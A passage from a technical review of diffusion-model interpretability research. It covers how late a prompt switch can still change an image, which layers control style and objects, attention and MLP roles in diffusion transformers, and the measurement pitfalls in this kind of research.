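Differences in how the studies define success may explain why Sammani and colleagues found an early deadline for style, while Wu and colleagues could change style late and Tinaz and colleagues found that style edits worked best in the middle steps. Sammani and colleagues counted a change as successful only if the judge agreed that the whole image was, say, a sketch. Tinaz and colleagues counted any increase in CLIP similarity to the target style, which might result from new texture on an otherwise unchanged photograph.

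The judge's question about colour also concerns only a table, although Sammani and colleagues group colour with global factors like weather. A table may fill much of the frame, so the early deadline for changing its colour may not apply to a hat or a button.

### Differences between models

In the two rectified-flow models, the chance of success dropped more sharply than in the other three, and often earlier. Using transformers instead of U-Nets cannot be the whole reason, because PixArt-α is also a transformer, and Sammani and colleagues group its behaviour with that of the U-Nets. But the five models also differ in training data, image size and guidance, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rectified flow.

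The scale also complicates the comparison, because the same share of steps left can mean different amounts of noise. When Yamamoto and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the noise time was still 0.77 with 54% of the steps left. If Sammani and colleagues' sampler spaced its noise levels in the same way, there was still more than three times as much noise as image at the 50% deadline for accessories. Comparing by noise level could therefore make the differences larger or smaller.

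A model can keep using its prompt until the end of generation, even if a new prompt can add an object such as a hat only early on. In *DifFRACT*'s measurements, over a third of the influence on features in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium still came from text at the end. The text may help the model refine a hat that is already there.

### Unusual combinations

The last point at which adding a concept to the prompt still makes it appear in the image can differ greatly between scenes. In SDXL, Sammani and colleagues could add a baby later in a playground than at a bus stop, but a teenager later at a bus stop than in a playground. They had to add medical scrubs earlier in a street than in a hospital, and a suit earlier in a hospital than in a street. In a living room, they had to add a horse earlier than a cat.

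Sammani and colleagues conclude that a concept has to be inserted earlier when it is unusual in its context. But how much the image has to change may matter just as much. An image of a playground probably already contains a small child, which the model can turn into a baby with little rearrangement. An image of a bus stop more likely contains an adult, whose size and pose are already partly determined. Comparing unusual additions that require small changes with common ones that require large changes would help separate the two explanations.

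Adding two concepts at once can also change how late each can be added. When Sammani and colleagues tried this in Stable Diffusion 2.1, each concept's curve stayed close to the one it had when added alone in four of the five pairs. In the fifth pair, "female" and "sketch", both concepts could be added later together than separately.

### Guidance and the timing of decisions

Sammani and colleagues left each model's guidance at its usual setting, and that setting affects the deadlines. In the two-value example, changing the prompt at σ = 0.5 gives a prediction of −0.91. Guidance with w = 2 would make it −0.74, a larger move towards the new prompt. Stronger guidance can therefore allow a later prompt change to still alter the image.

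Guidance can also make the original decision happen sooner. Handke and colleagues measured this on EDM2-XS, a model trained on ImageNet. Applying guidance at every step made the classes distinguishable at higher noise levels than they were without it. Limiting guidance to the range of noise levels that gave the best FID changed the timing little, because most classes were already settled before that range began.

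That test built on *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality* (Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues, 2024), which found that guidance is harmful at high noise levels, helpful at medium levels and largely unnecessary at low levels. Using guidance only at medium levels improved the best FID on ImageNet at 512 by 512 pixels from 1.81 to 1.40. It also saved computation, because only guided steps require running the denoiser twice. The approach improved SDXL's images too.

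The denoiser still receives the prompt outside the guided range, so the prompt can still have most influence at early steps. The sampler only stops exaggerating its effect. A likely reason early exaggeration does harm is that it pushes many different starting points towards the same kind of layout, which reduces variety.

### Using the curves to edit images

Sammani and colleagues also used the curves to choose when to switch prompts for an edit. They averaged the curves within a category, such as age, and switched at the step where the average success reached a chosen level. They tested this on 88 prompt pairs with 20 seeds each, or 1,760 edited images.

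They compared it with two other editing methods, Stable Flow and NTI+P2P, which combines Prompt-to-Prompt with a technique for editing real photographs. They used three CLIP scores, all better when higher, to measure how similar the edited image is to the original, how well it matches the new prompt, and how well the change in the image matches the change in the prompt.

| Method | Similarity to original | Match to new prompt | Direction of change |
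|---|---|---|---|
| NTI+P2P | 0.867 | 0.222 | 0.098 |
| Stable Flow | 0.832 | 0.215 | 0.063 |
| Switch at 30% success | 0.934 | 0.213 | 0.101 |
| Switch at 50% success | 0.889 | 0.224 | 0.139 |
| Switch at 60% success | 0.863 | 0.229 | 0.153 |
| Switch at 70% success | 0.835 | 0.234 | 0.168 |
| Switch at 90% success | 0.768 | 0.245 | 0.196 |

Sammani and colleagues recommend switching between the 50% and 70% points, and say that their method beats both other methods on every measure. It does at 50%, though it matches the new prompt only slightly better. At 60% and 70%, its edited images are less similar to the originals than NTI+P2P's. An earlier switch always gives a stronger edit and preserves less of the image, so the best setting depends on which matters more.

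The method also takes a lot of computation to set up. With 50 possible switching steps and 100 seeds, one curve requires 5,000 finished images. Sammani and colleagues suggest testing fewer steps to reduce the computation.

### Why removal is harder to time

Sammani and colleagues also ran this test in reverse on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, for example by starting with "an old person" and switching to "a person". Removal usually stopped working considerably earlier than insertion, but the timing varied with the concept and the prompt. They did not use removal as a main measure because it mixes several effects. Starting with the concept commits the model to it from the first step, and replacing night with morning is a different kind of change from leaving something out.

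The neutral prompt is part of the problem, because "a person" can be old. In the two-value example, suppose a generation is at x = 0.5 when σ = 1. Switching to a prompt that treats both values as equally likely gives a prediction of 0.46, and the generation still ends at +1. At x = −0.5, however, switching to the prompt that favours +1 changed the result from −1 to +1. The last point at which a prompt change can add a feature can therefore differ from the last point at which it can remove one, even if the generation is equally committed in both cases.

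A negative prompt, which names what the image should not contain, is a more direct way to remove something than switching to a neutral prompt. *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (2024) found that negative prompts take effect much later than positive ones, and that using them too early can distort the image's structure. It recommends introducing them in the middle of generation. So if switching to a neutral prompt fails to remove something, that is poor evidence that it can no longer be removed.

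### Readable, changeable and visible

A property of the final image may be readable from the network, visible in the predicted clean image and still changeable, all at the same step, because reading it only predicts how the generation will end under the current prompt. In the two-value generation at x = −0.5 and σ = 1, a result of −1 can be predicted from the negative sign of x if the prompt stays the same. The property is only partly visible, since the predicted clean value is −0.46. A new prompt can still change the result to +1.

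Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *From Seeds to Semantics*, tested how well a trained classifier could predict whether a generated face would be smiling from the noisy image. They used a model that makes faces without a prompt and a deterministic sampler, so the starting noise fully determined the answer. But from that noise alone, the classifier was right only 60.87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy generally rose smoothly during generation, with no sudden jump.

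What counts as "visible" depends just as much on the test. *CAST* (2026) used CLIP to measure how well the predicted clean image matched the prompt. The score levelled off after about 11% of the generation in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 14% in Qwen-Image-2512 and 21% in FLUX.2-dev, when the main layout was already visible. But an image can match its prompt well overall before details the prompt doesn't mention are clear. After 21% of the steps, Yamamoto and colleagues' vision-language model still got most questions about such details wrong.

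The results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 can be put on one approximate scale:

| Share of generation left | Result | Type of measurement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | Match between predicted image and prompt levels off | Visible |
| 0.79 | Oracle correctly answers 66.6% of questions about details not in the prompt | Readable |
| 0.79 | Vision-language model answers 43.5% of the same questions from the predicted image | Visible |
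| 0.69 | Latest switch that adds a physical trait half the time | Changeable |
| 0.53 | Latest switch that adds an accessory half the time | Changeable |

These figures come from different versions of the model and concern different properties, so they don't give an exact order. The oracle's 0.79 is the earliest step that Yamamoto and colleagues tested, so details may have been readable earlier. Still, the table suggests that much of an image is readable, and its layout visible, well before prompt changes stop working.

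A property may already be settled at an early step even if it is hard to read then. The oracle became much better at questions about colour after its first tested step, whereas Sammani and colleagues found that colour can be changed only early on. These results are compatible because low accuracy doesn't show that the information is missing. They also involve different objects, a hat and a table.

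A new prompt can still change a property that fresh random noise probably would not. Khilar (2026), in *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?*, timed commitment with a version of the cloning test, which restarts unfinished images with fresh noise. In the two-value example at x = −0.5 and σ = 1, fresh noise would reverse the result only 27% of the time, while the new prompt reverses it every time.

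## Which parts of the network do what

Switching the prompt during generation tests the whole denoiser at once. To learn what a single layer or attention head contributes, researchers change only that component and compare the results.

### Three ways to test a component

Ablation removes a component, usually by setting its output to zero, and measures how much the model's performance drops. Activation patching replaces a component's output with its output from another run, such as one with a different prompt. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of such a replacement.

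Removing a component tests whether it is necessary for an effect, and restoring it tests whether it is sufficient, given what the other components are doing, so the two tests can give opposite results. Suppose two layers each contribute 1 when the prompt mentions Van Gogh and 0 when it doesn't, and the picture takes on his style if the total is at least 1. Removing either layer changes nothing, because the other is enough. But copying one layer's output from a run with Van Gogh in the prompt into a run without him makes the style appear. If the style needs a total of 2, removing either layer destroys it, and restoring only one layer does nothing.

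Setting an output to zero may also give later layers an input unlike any they received in training, so some of the damage may come from the unfamiliar input rather than from the loss of the component's function. Activation patching mostly avoids this problem by using outputs from a real run. But its result depends on which run is used, and the copied output may carry over much else from the other image, as in Yamamoto and colleagues' swaps.

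Activation patching also needs a new generation for every component. Attribution patching, which Yamamoto and colleagues used, needs less computation because one backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all components. It estimates a component's effect by multiplying the change in its output by the gradient, which works well only if the measured property changes roughly linearly with that output. If the property is tanh(a) and the output a falls from 3 to 0, the gradient at a = 3 is about 0.01, so the estimate is −0.03, while the true effect is almost −1. Averaging the gradient between the two runs, as Yamamoto and colleagues did, reduces this error.

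### The text encoder

The prompt first passes through the text encoder. In *Diffusion Lens*, Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024) studied the encoder by stopping it early. They took the vectors for the whole prompt after a given layer, applied the encoder's final normalisation, and generated an image from them as usual. They did this at every fourth layer of two encoders, CLIP in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and T5 in DeepFloyd. Human annotators and GPT-4V then answered questions about the images.

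Simple prompts needed fewer layers. In DeepFloyd, single objects appeared between layers 4 and 16, objects with a colour between layers 16 and 20, and pairs of coloured objects between layers 20 and 24. Early layers often contained the right objects but not the right relation between them. For "a cake on a cloud", layer 8 gave a cake decorated with a cloud, and only the final layer put the cake on the cloud. Common animals, such as kangaroos, appeared by layer 8, while rare ones mostly needed the top layers.

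Images from the T5 text encoder went from an unspecified animal to a mammal to the right species, whereas the first meaningful image from the CLIP text encoder already resembled the final animal. When a prompt had two nouns, the first to appear in CLIP's images tended to be the first in the sentence. In T5's images, it tended to be the noun that the other depends on grammatically, regardless of word order.

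However, the denoiser learned to use only the final layer's vectors, so an early layer that gives a poor image may still contain the information in a form the denoiser can't use. The lens also decodes everything the encoder has accumulated up to a layer. *Decoding Vision Transformers* (2025) points out that Toker and colleagues did not use it to show what individual parts of a layer contribute.

### Where words affect the image

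Basu, Zhao and colleagues applied activation patching to Stable Diffusion in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023). They added random noise to the vector of a key word, such as an artist's name, so that the image no longer matched the prompt. Then they restored one layer's output from the normal run at every denoising step and used CLIP to check whether the image matched the prompt again.

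In the U-Net, restoring any of several layers helped, and the useful layers differed between attributes. The first self-attention layer mattered for style but not for objects, actions or colours. Cross-attention layers generally had little effect, although they bring the text into the U-Net. In the text encoder, only the first self-attention layer at the last token of the subject mattered. Basu and colleagues contrast this with language models, where earlier research had traced facts to the middle MLP layers.

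Restoring an early layer lets all the later layers process the restored information, whereas the lens skips them. This may explain why restoration identifies a single early location even though, with the lens, rare animals emerge only in late layers of the encoder.

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, found the same single location in Stable Diffusion 2.1 but none in the text encoders of the newer models SDXL and DeepFloyd. They therefore tested giving a few neighbouring cross-attention layers a different prompt from the rest. For example, most layers might receive "a house in the style of Van Gogh" while those few receive a version without the artist. If the style disappears, those few layers control it. The table shows the first layer of the group that controlled each kind of content, where "facts" are things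 like who the British monarch is.

| Model | Objects | Facts | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| SDXL | 15 | 45 | 45 |

Each group contained three to five of SDXL's 70 cross-attention layers. In DeepFloyd, however, the location depended on the prompt. Layers from 6 onwards controlled the British monarch, and those from 12 onwards the US president.

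The two studies' apparent disagreement about cross-attention may reflect the same difference between removal and restoration as in the Van Gogh example. Restoring one cross-attention layer was not enough while the others still received the damaged prompt. Removing the style from the prompt for a few layers was enough to lose it, even though the others still received the full prompt. Neither result shows where the model stores what Van Gogh's brushwork looks like. The prompt swap identifies layers where the words affect the image, but other layers may turn that effect into brushstrokes.

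Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, extended the prompt swap to three transformers: PixArt-α, FLUX and SANA. Instead of trying groups of neighbouring blocks, they first ranked all blocks by how much the relevant words add to the image tokens. For one word and one image token, this is the length of the vector

Σ aₕvₕWₕ

where the sum runs over attention heads, aₕ is the attention weight, vₕ is the word's value vector and Wₕ is the head's output matrix. Unlike an attention map, this measure also counts what the word contributes. A weight of 0.5 on a vector of length 0.2 adds less than a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5.

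They then gave the top-ranked blocks a neutral prompt, such as "a character" instead of "the Batman". Swapping the prompt in four blocks of PixArt-α removed the recognisable style of about 80% of the artists tested. Removing Picasso's style took 6 to 8 blocks, and removing Van Gogh's took about 12. In FLUX, copyrighted characters, landmarks and celebrities disappeared after fewer swaps than animals did.

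Zarei and colleagues interpret this as a sign that knowledge of animals is more spread out. The neutral prompts might also contribute, because "an animal" could produce the right species by chance more easily than "a character" could produce Batman. Knowledge was also concentrated in a narrow set of blocks in SANA but more spread out in PixArt-α, so layer numbers found in one model are a poor guide to another.

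### The bottleneck and choices the prompt leaves open

Swapping prompts can't show where the network makes a choice that the prompt never mentions. For example, "a photo of a person" doesn't specify a gender, but the image usually shows one. Researchers have often looked for such choices at the U-Net's bottleneck, whose activations they call h-space. Kwon and colleagues showed in 2023 that these activations can serve as a semantic representation. As with a sparse autoencoder's features, one can add a direction to these activations during generation to edit the image, for example to make a face older. Later methods differ mainly in how they find the direction. Latent Direction discovers directions automatically, H-Distribution uses a classifier trained on bottleneck activations, and DiffLens selects features from a sparse autoencoder.

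Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, question whether the bottleneck is the best place to intervene. They generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 from prompts that left an attribute unspecified, and labelled the images with a classifier. They trained linear probes to predict the label from each layer's activations, averaged over the image. The probes did better after self-attention layers than after cross-attention layers, and did best towards the middle of the network.

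The design of cross-attention may explain part of this difference. If every image has the same prompt, the value vectors in a cross-attention layer are the same for every image, and only the weights on them can vary. The layer therefore has little capacity to represent details that the prompt leaves open, a limit that self-attention doesn't have.

To test the layers causally, they added the probes' weights as directions at two to four self-attention layers. The scores below measure how far the proportions of each group in the generated images are from the target proportions, so lower is better. If the target for gender is an even split, the original model's score of 0.564 means about 90% of the images show the same gender.

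| Method | Place of edit | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | none | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Kwon and colleagues' method | bottleneck | 0.408 | 0.682 | 0.524 |
| H-Distribution | bottleneck | 0.222 | 0.506 | 0.544 |
| Latent Direction | bottleneck | 0.305 | 0.052 | 0.175 |
| DiffLens | bottleneck | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.401 |
| Zaleska and colleagues' method | self-attention | 0.087 | 0.133 | 0.266 |

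Zaleska and colleagues call self-attention layers the most effective point for intervention, but for each attribute at least one bottleneck method has a lower score. DiffLens also has a better FID for gender and age. The self-attention method, however, follows the prompt more closely, and its results are more even across the three attributes than those of any single rival. Results vary so much among the bottleneck methods that the way of finding a direction seems to matter at least as much as the layer. Strong results at the bottleneck also don't mean that the attribute is determined there, since the skip connections carry information around it.

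### Attention and MLPs in a diffusion transformer

A diffusion transformer is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP, and has no bottleneck. *How Do DiTs Denoise?* (Kang, Chen and Cheng, 2026) proposes that attention acts as an aggregator and the MLP as a predictor. For each patch, attention selects other patches that help to denoise it and combines them into a summary. The MLP then turns this summary into an estimate of the clean patch.

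The patch models of Kamb and Ganguli and their successors divide up in the same way, but at a given position and noise level they select the same surrounding pixels for every image. A transformer's attention weights depend on the image. Its MLP has no access to training patches, but uses pairs of learned vectors called keys and values:

MLP(s) = Σ gelu(s·kᵣ + bᵣ) vᵣ + constant

Here, s is the summary, kᵣ is a key, bᵣ is an offset, and vᵣ is the matching value. The function gelu leaves large positive scores almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. If two keys score 2 and −2, the MLP adds 1.95 times the first value and subtracts 0.05 times the second.

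Kang and colleagues first tested whether attention selects useful patches. They used two models trained on CelebA faces and two trained on ImageNet, with 256 patches per image. For each patch, they ranked the others by one model's attention weights, averaged over all layers and heads. They then restricted a second model to the top-ranked patches and measured how much its denoising error rose.

At low noise (t = 0.1), this ranking worked better than fixed rules based on distance, sensitivity or correlations between pixels. The advantage was clear when the model could use only 32 patches. At high noise (t = 0.9), taking the nearest patches worked as well or better, especially on ImageNet. Rankings from a model of a different size were also useful, so they reflect something about the images as well as the network.

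Like Kamb and Ganguli's networks, the model needs a wider area at earlier steps. When limited to the 32 nearest patches, the larger ImageNet model had 7% higher error than with the full image at t = 0.5, and 22% higher error at the earlier step t = 0.8. As generation proceeds, attention therefore depends less on covering a broad area and more on selecting patches that suit the particular image. This change in how attention selects context doesn't show that work moves between attention and the MLPs, and the theory gives both the same roles at every step.

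The test has a weakness, which Kang and colleagues acknowledge. The first model uses the whole noisy image to rank the patches, so the ranking can carry information about patches that the second model isn't supposed to use.

A second experiment replaced the separate MLPs with layers that all use one shared set of keys and values. In 12-layer models with about the same number of weights, this gave a lower FID on all three datasets. So layers can share a memory for predicting patches, though this doesn't show that ordinary MLPs act as such a memory.

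The third experiment split attention into two parts. The query and key matrices (QK) determine which patches receive weight, and the value and output matrices (VO) determine what each patch contributes. Kang and colleagues retrained face models on other pictures, including artistic portraits and animal faces, then copied only some of the changes back into the original model. The pictures still resembled the original model's when it received the new QK, but looked more like the retrained model's when it received the new VO and MLP.

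They also adapted three face models to MetFaces, a small set of artistic portraits, by training only one part at a time. The number of trainable weights was the same for every part. These are the FIDs:

| Part trained | 64 × 64 model | 128 × 128 model | 256 × 256 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| QK | 58.7 | 82.0 | 80.2 |
| VO | 54.9 | 74.7 | 76.8 |
| MLP | 54.5 | 73.6 | 75.5 |
| VO and MLP | 54.4 | 74.0 | 75.2 |

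Training VO worked almost as well as training the MLP, even though VO is part of attention. This supports a division between choosing patches (QK) and processing their content (VO and the MLP) better than one between attention and MLPs. The result may also depend partly on the data, since faces and portraits have similar layouts, so QK had little to relearn.

Kang and colleagues say that the link between their theory and real networks remains indirect. The algebra describes one layer, but after the first block every token mixes information from many patches, so a change to an MLP can alter which patches later attention layers select. They suggest testing the account by intervening directly on attention weights and activations.

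### The claim of full circuits

A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a task, with a known role for each component and known connections between them. Roy (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Diffusion Models*, claims to have found circuits in a diffusion model, including eight attention mechanisms with separate roles such as edge detection and texture analysis. According to the abstract, ablations raised the error by 25.6% to 128.3%, but the results section gives 23.5% to 153.8%.

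Roy built a model with 262 million weights for 64 by 64 pixel faces, and used 2,000 artificial faces and 2,000 from CelebA. The model combines a U-Net with attention layers. Roy justifies this design partly by mistakenly saying that Stable Diffusion has no explicit self-attention. Chen and colleagues, for example, took the activations for their probes from its self-attention layers.

The ablations removed whole groups of layers. On artificial faces at t = 0.3, removing the middle layers raised the squared error from 0.0246 to 0.0624, and removing the early encoder layers raised it to 0.0304. This suggests that the middle layers matter more at that noise level, but the result is not evidence about the eight attention roles. Roy acknowledges that testing those would require ablating individual heads, which the study did not do.

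The evidence for these roles is largely entropy, which measures how widely a head spreads its attention. A head that attends equally to n patches has an entropy of log₂ n. The main table gives 3.18 for edge detection and 3.09 for texture analysis, each corresponding to about 9 patches. These values are too similar to distinguish an edge detector from a texture detector. The abstract, however, gives 4.16 for texture analysis, or about 18 patches. The table also covers only three of the eight heads.

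Roy repeated the training with five random seeds. Average attention entropy stayed stable, but the results did not support the claim that real faces need more complex circuits than artificial ones. The ratio between the two was 1.01 ± 0.11, so either kind could need the more complex circuits. Roy offers the code and data only on request, which makes the other findings harder to check.

The best circuit work on language models has identified individual heads, traced what each one passes to the next, and tested whether the proposed circuit can perform the task with the rest of the network disabled. Roy's study does none of these things. The prompt swaps are better evidence about causes, but they locate groups of layers without explaining the computation inside them. *DifFRACT* comes closer to following connections by tracing 20 features back to text and image tokens, but it doesn't fully explain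 how a diffusion model draws even one kind of object.

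## Why generation over time is hard to study, and which models remain unexplained

A diffusion model runs the same network dozens of times on its own output, often with fresh randomness along the way, whereas an image classifier runs its network once. Lakhani and colleagues consider this a problem that other generative models don't pose. Of the 81 studies they reviewed, 35 mainly analysed latents and activations, while 14 mainly analysed how the image develops over the steps.

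### One network for every noise level

The denoiser's weights never change during generation, but its inputs go from almost pure noise to an almost clean image. The same layer may therefore serve a different purpose at different steps, and an activation that is normal at one noise level may be extreme at another. A tool fitted at one step can fail at a later one even if the network still has the information, as Yamamoto and colleagues' oracles did.

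Fitting a separate tool for each step avoids this problem but loses the connection between steps. *TIDE* keeps the connection by giving one tool the noise level as an input. This corrects only for differences that rescaling and shifting can remove, so the results would still be misleading if a direction changed meaning between steps.

Shared weights also make it hard to change what the network does at one step, because changing any weight affects every step. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation*, solved this for models that make an image in four steps. They left the original weights unchanged and added a learned constant to each channel of each block's output only during the first step. The same method would work for any step of any model.

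Copying activations from one step to another gives results that are harder to interpret. An activation from step 10 comes from a much noisier image than the network normally processes at step 30, so any damage to the output could come from this mismatch rather than from the activation's content. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), a study of a diffusion model that writes text, lists this kind of patching as an open problem. Its researchers also struggled with the logit lens, which decodes a middle layer's activations as if they came from the last layer. They find it plausible that some components specialise in early steps and others in late ones, but did not test this.

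### Later steps can erase or enlarge a change

The two-value example shows how much the effect of an edit depends on the steps that follow. With an ideal denoiser, a deterministic sampler and a noise level of σ = 0.5, a generation at x = −0.005 will end at −1. Adding 0.01 makes x positive, so the generation ends at +1 instead. A generation at x = 1 ends at +1 with or without the added 0.01.

If an edit leaves the finished image unchanged, the edited component may be irrelevant, or later steps may have corrected the edit's effect. A dramatic change may mean that the component is important, or that the generation was already close to a tipping point.

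The best remedy so far is to measure the effect twice, once in the predicted clean image right after the edit and once in the finished image. If the effect appears at first and then fades, the later steps removed it. A random edit of the same size, made at the same step, shows how much the sampler would enlarge any disturbance. Few of the studies in earlier sections include both checks.

### Information that travels around an edit

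In a U-Net, the skip connections carry unedited activations around an edit at the bottleneck. If the edit fails, the bottleneck may still matter, because the rest of the network may have recovered the original content from those activations. A researcher can test this by also editing the skip connections or replacing their activations with those from another generation.

Classifier-free guidance opens another route, because the sampler combines each run that receives the prompt with one that doesn't. It also makes the reported strength of an edit hard to interpret or compare across papers, because the effect depends on how the researcher applies the edit to the two runs. At the guidance scale of 7 that Tang and colleagues used for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the same edit can have up to 13 times as much effect on the guided estimate when applied one way rather than another.

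Researchers can handle this by choosing the runs deliberately and reporting the choice, as Surkov and colleagues did. The problem doesn't arise with the four-step models, because Tang and colleagues ran them at a guidance scale of 1, which involves no second run.

### Separating new content from old

With 50 steps, each step changes the noisy latent only a little and the prompt stays the same, so most of a layer's computation repeats the previous step's. If an activation's values at consecutive steps have a correlation of 0.95, about 90% of the variance at the later step is predictable from the earlier one, and only about 10% is new.

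A probe that can decode a dog's position at step 20 can almost certainly decode it at step 21 too. The second result is hardly independent evidence, and neither result shows when the network determined the position.

To address this, Yeung and colleagues predicted each step's activations from the previous step's with a linear formula and studied what was left over. But if the network re-encodes old content nonlinearly, the formula fails to predict it and the method counts it as new. As a better safeguard, they changed the prompt at a known step and checked whether the method found that step.

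### Converting between noise schedules

A noise time or step number means little without its noise schedule. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) puts schedules on a common scale. For an image mixed as αx_0 + σε,

SNR = α² / σ²

Ho and colleagues' schedule gives α², often written ᾱ, at each level, and σ² = 1 − ᾱ. In rectified flow, α is 1 − t and σ is t, so the SNR is ((1 − t)/t)². In Karras and colleagues' formulation, α is always 1, so the SNR is 1/σ².

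Suppose a paper reports that something happens at t = 0.3 on Ho and colleagues' schedule. At that point ᾱ is 0.396, so the SNR is 0.396/0.604, or 0.66. Rectified flow has the same SNR when (1 − t)/t equals the square root of 0.66, or 0.81, which gives t = 1/1.81, or 0.55. The table gives more conversions.

| Ho and colleagues' t | SNR | Rectified flow t | Karras and colleagues' σ |
|---|---|---|---|
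| 0.1 | 8.7 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.085 | 0.77 | 3.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.0070 | 0.92 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 0.00028 | 0.98 | 60 |

At t = 0.5, a rectified-flow model has a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, about 12 times that of a model on Ho and colleagues' schedule. If both models settle the image's class "halfway", they do so at very different noise levels.

If a paper gives only a step number, the reader also needs to know how the sampler spaced its steps. Yamamoto and colleagues' run of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was still at t = 0.91 at step 6 of 28, so more than a fifth of the steps covered less than a tenth of the scale.

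Matching SNRs removes only the difference between schedules. The formula gives comparable SNRs only if the clean data has the same variance in both models, but autoencoders can scale their latents differently. Doubling the latents' standard deviation quadruples the real signal power while α and σ stay the same. Image size also matters, since Biroli and colleagues found that the class of a larger image stays detectable under more noise. A fair comparison of two models therefore needs the same image size, data scaling and, ideally, prompts.

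### Errors in the judges

One timing curve requires thousands of images, too many to check by hand, so researchers use other models to classify them. Suppose a classifier misses a hat in 10% of the images that have one and detects a hat in 5% of those that don't. If half the images contain a hat, the measured share is 47.5%, close to the true one. If 5% contain one, the measured share is 9.25%, almost twice the true one. Because the measured curve never falls below 5%, a late prompt change can appear to work occasionally even when it never does.

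If people label a sample of the images, a researcher can estimate both error rates and correct the result:

true share = (reported share − false alarms) / (1 − false alarms − misses)

For the reported 9.25%, this gives 0.0425/0.85, or 5%. The correction assumes that the error rates are the same at every step. They may not be, because a late edit often leaves a half-formed object that is harder to judge than a clear one. To check this, people would need to label images from each stage separately.

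Measures of quality have no such error rate, because they have no agreed right answer. Tang and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion 3 Medium with a faster four-step version of it. Here are some of the results:

| Measure | Original | Four-step version | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | 32.15 | 37.38 | Original |
| CLIP match to prompt | 0.353 | 0.344 | Original |
| PickScore | 22.52 | 22.65 | Four-step version |
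| HPS | 0.290 | 0.309 | Four-step version |
| Aesthetic score | 5.33 | 5.61 | Four-step version |

PickScore and HPS come from models trained to predict which images people prefer. A study that used only one of these measures could have reached either conclusion, depending on the measure. Lakhani and colleagues add that FID and similar scores come from work on older kinds of generative model and may reveal little about how an image develops over the steps.

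### The cost of storing a generation

Recording what the network does takes a lot of storage. The bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 64 positions with 1,280 channels each, or 81,920 numbers. Over 50 steps, that is about 4.1 million numbers per image. For 50,000 images, the size of Yeung and colleagues' collection, the total is about 205 billion numbers, or 410 GB at two bytes each. Also saving the runs without the prompt would double this.

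All of that is for a single layer. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, each of the 24 blocks outputs 1,024 image tokens of 1,536 numbers each. Saving every block's output over 28 steps means storing about 1.06 billion numbers, or 2.1 GB, for one image. 50,000 images would take about 106 terabytes, not counting the text tokens, the attention weights or the run without the prompt.

Researchers save space by keeping only part of the data. Yeung and colleagues kept 6 of the 50 steps, which cut storage from 410 GB to 49 GB, but a researcher can't tell from those 6 at which of the eight or so steps in each gap a change happened. In one experiment, Huang and colleagues trained on a random sixteenth of the image tokens. With a deterministic sampler, a researcher can instead save only the prompt and the starting noise and rerun the generation. This takes more computation but loses nothing, as long as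 the software and hardware reproduce the run exactly.

The computing resources required also help explain why most studies of a network's internals look at one layer or train a separate tool for each layer. Following a feature through several layers and many steps at once takes resources that grow with the number of layers times the number of steps.

### The models researchers have explained

Most findings about the insides of diffusion models come from models whose weights anyone can download, and many of these models are old.

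| Model | Released | Denoiser | Main findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karras and colleagues' networks | 2022 | U-Net | Early steps follow a linear formula |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 | 2022 | U-Net | Probes for depth and objects, most sparse autoencoders |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 | 2022 | U-Net | Word maps, text-encoder layers, prompt switching |
| DiT-XL | 2022 | Transformer | Class threshold and distant context |
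| SDXL and SDXL Turbo | 2023 | U-Net | Sparse autoencoders reused across steps |
| PixArt-α | 2023 | Transformer | Sparse autoencoder that receives the noise level |
| Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 | 2024 | Transformer | Class threshold, questions about unfinished images |
| FLUX.1 | 2024 | Transformer | Concept maps, influence of text at each step |
| FLUX.2-dev and Qwen-Image-2512 | 2025 | Transformer | When the main layout becomes visible |

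The last row is the weakest because its result comes from comparing predicted clean images with their prompts, without examining anything inside the network. The theory of why models make new images is based on even smaller systems than the table suggests, mostly networks trained without prompts on images 32 or 64 pixels across.

Lakhani and colleagues' counts show the same pattern. Besides the 35 studies of Stable Diffusion's U-Net, 16 involved the original type of U-Net that Ho and colleagues used, and 18 involved improved versions. A few studies appear in more than one group.

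Explanations are partial even for models with open weights. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) points out that earlier work on semantic directions and sparse autoencoders gives no circuit-level account of how a diffusion model carries out a discrete rule. The study looks for such an account in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. That task is very different from drawing a street scene.

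### What makers have disclosed

It is often unclear whether these findings apply to the image systems that most people use. OpenAI (2025) described DALL·E as a diffusion model, but described the image generator it released in GPT-4o in March 2025 as autoregressive. An autoregressive model builds an image piece by piece and has no noise levels, so results about noise time, critical windows and the order of frequencies do not directly apply to it.

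OpenAI has since disclosed less. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) covers training data, safety filters and watermarks, but not how the model makes an image. These systems are heavily used. Willison (2026), in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, quotes OpenAI's figure of more than 3 billion images but does not give the period it covers.

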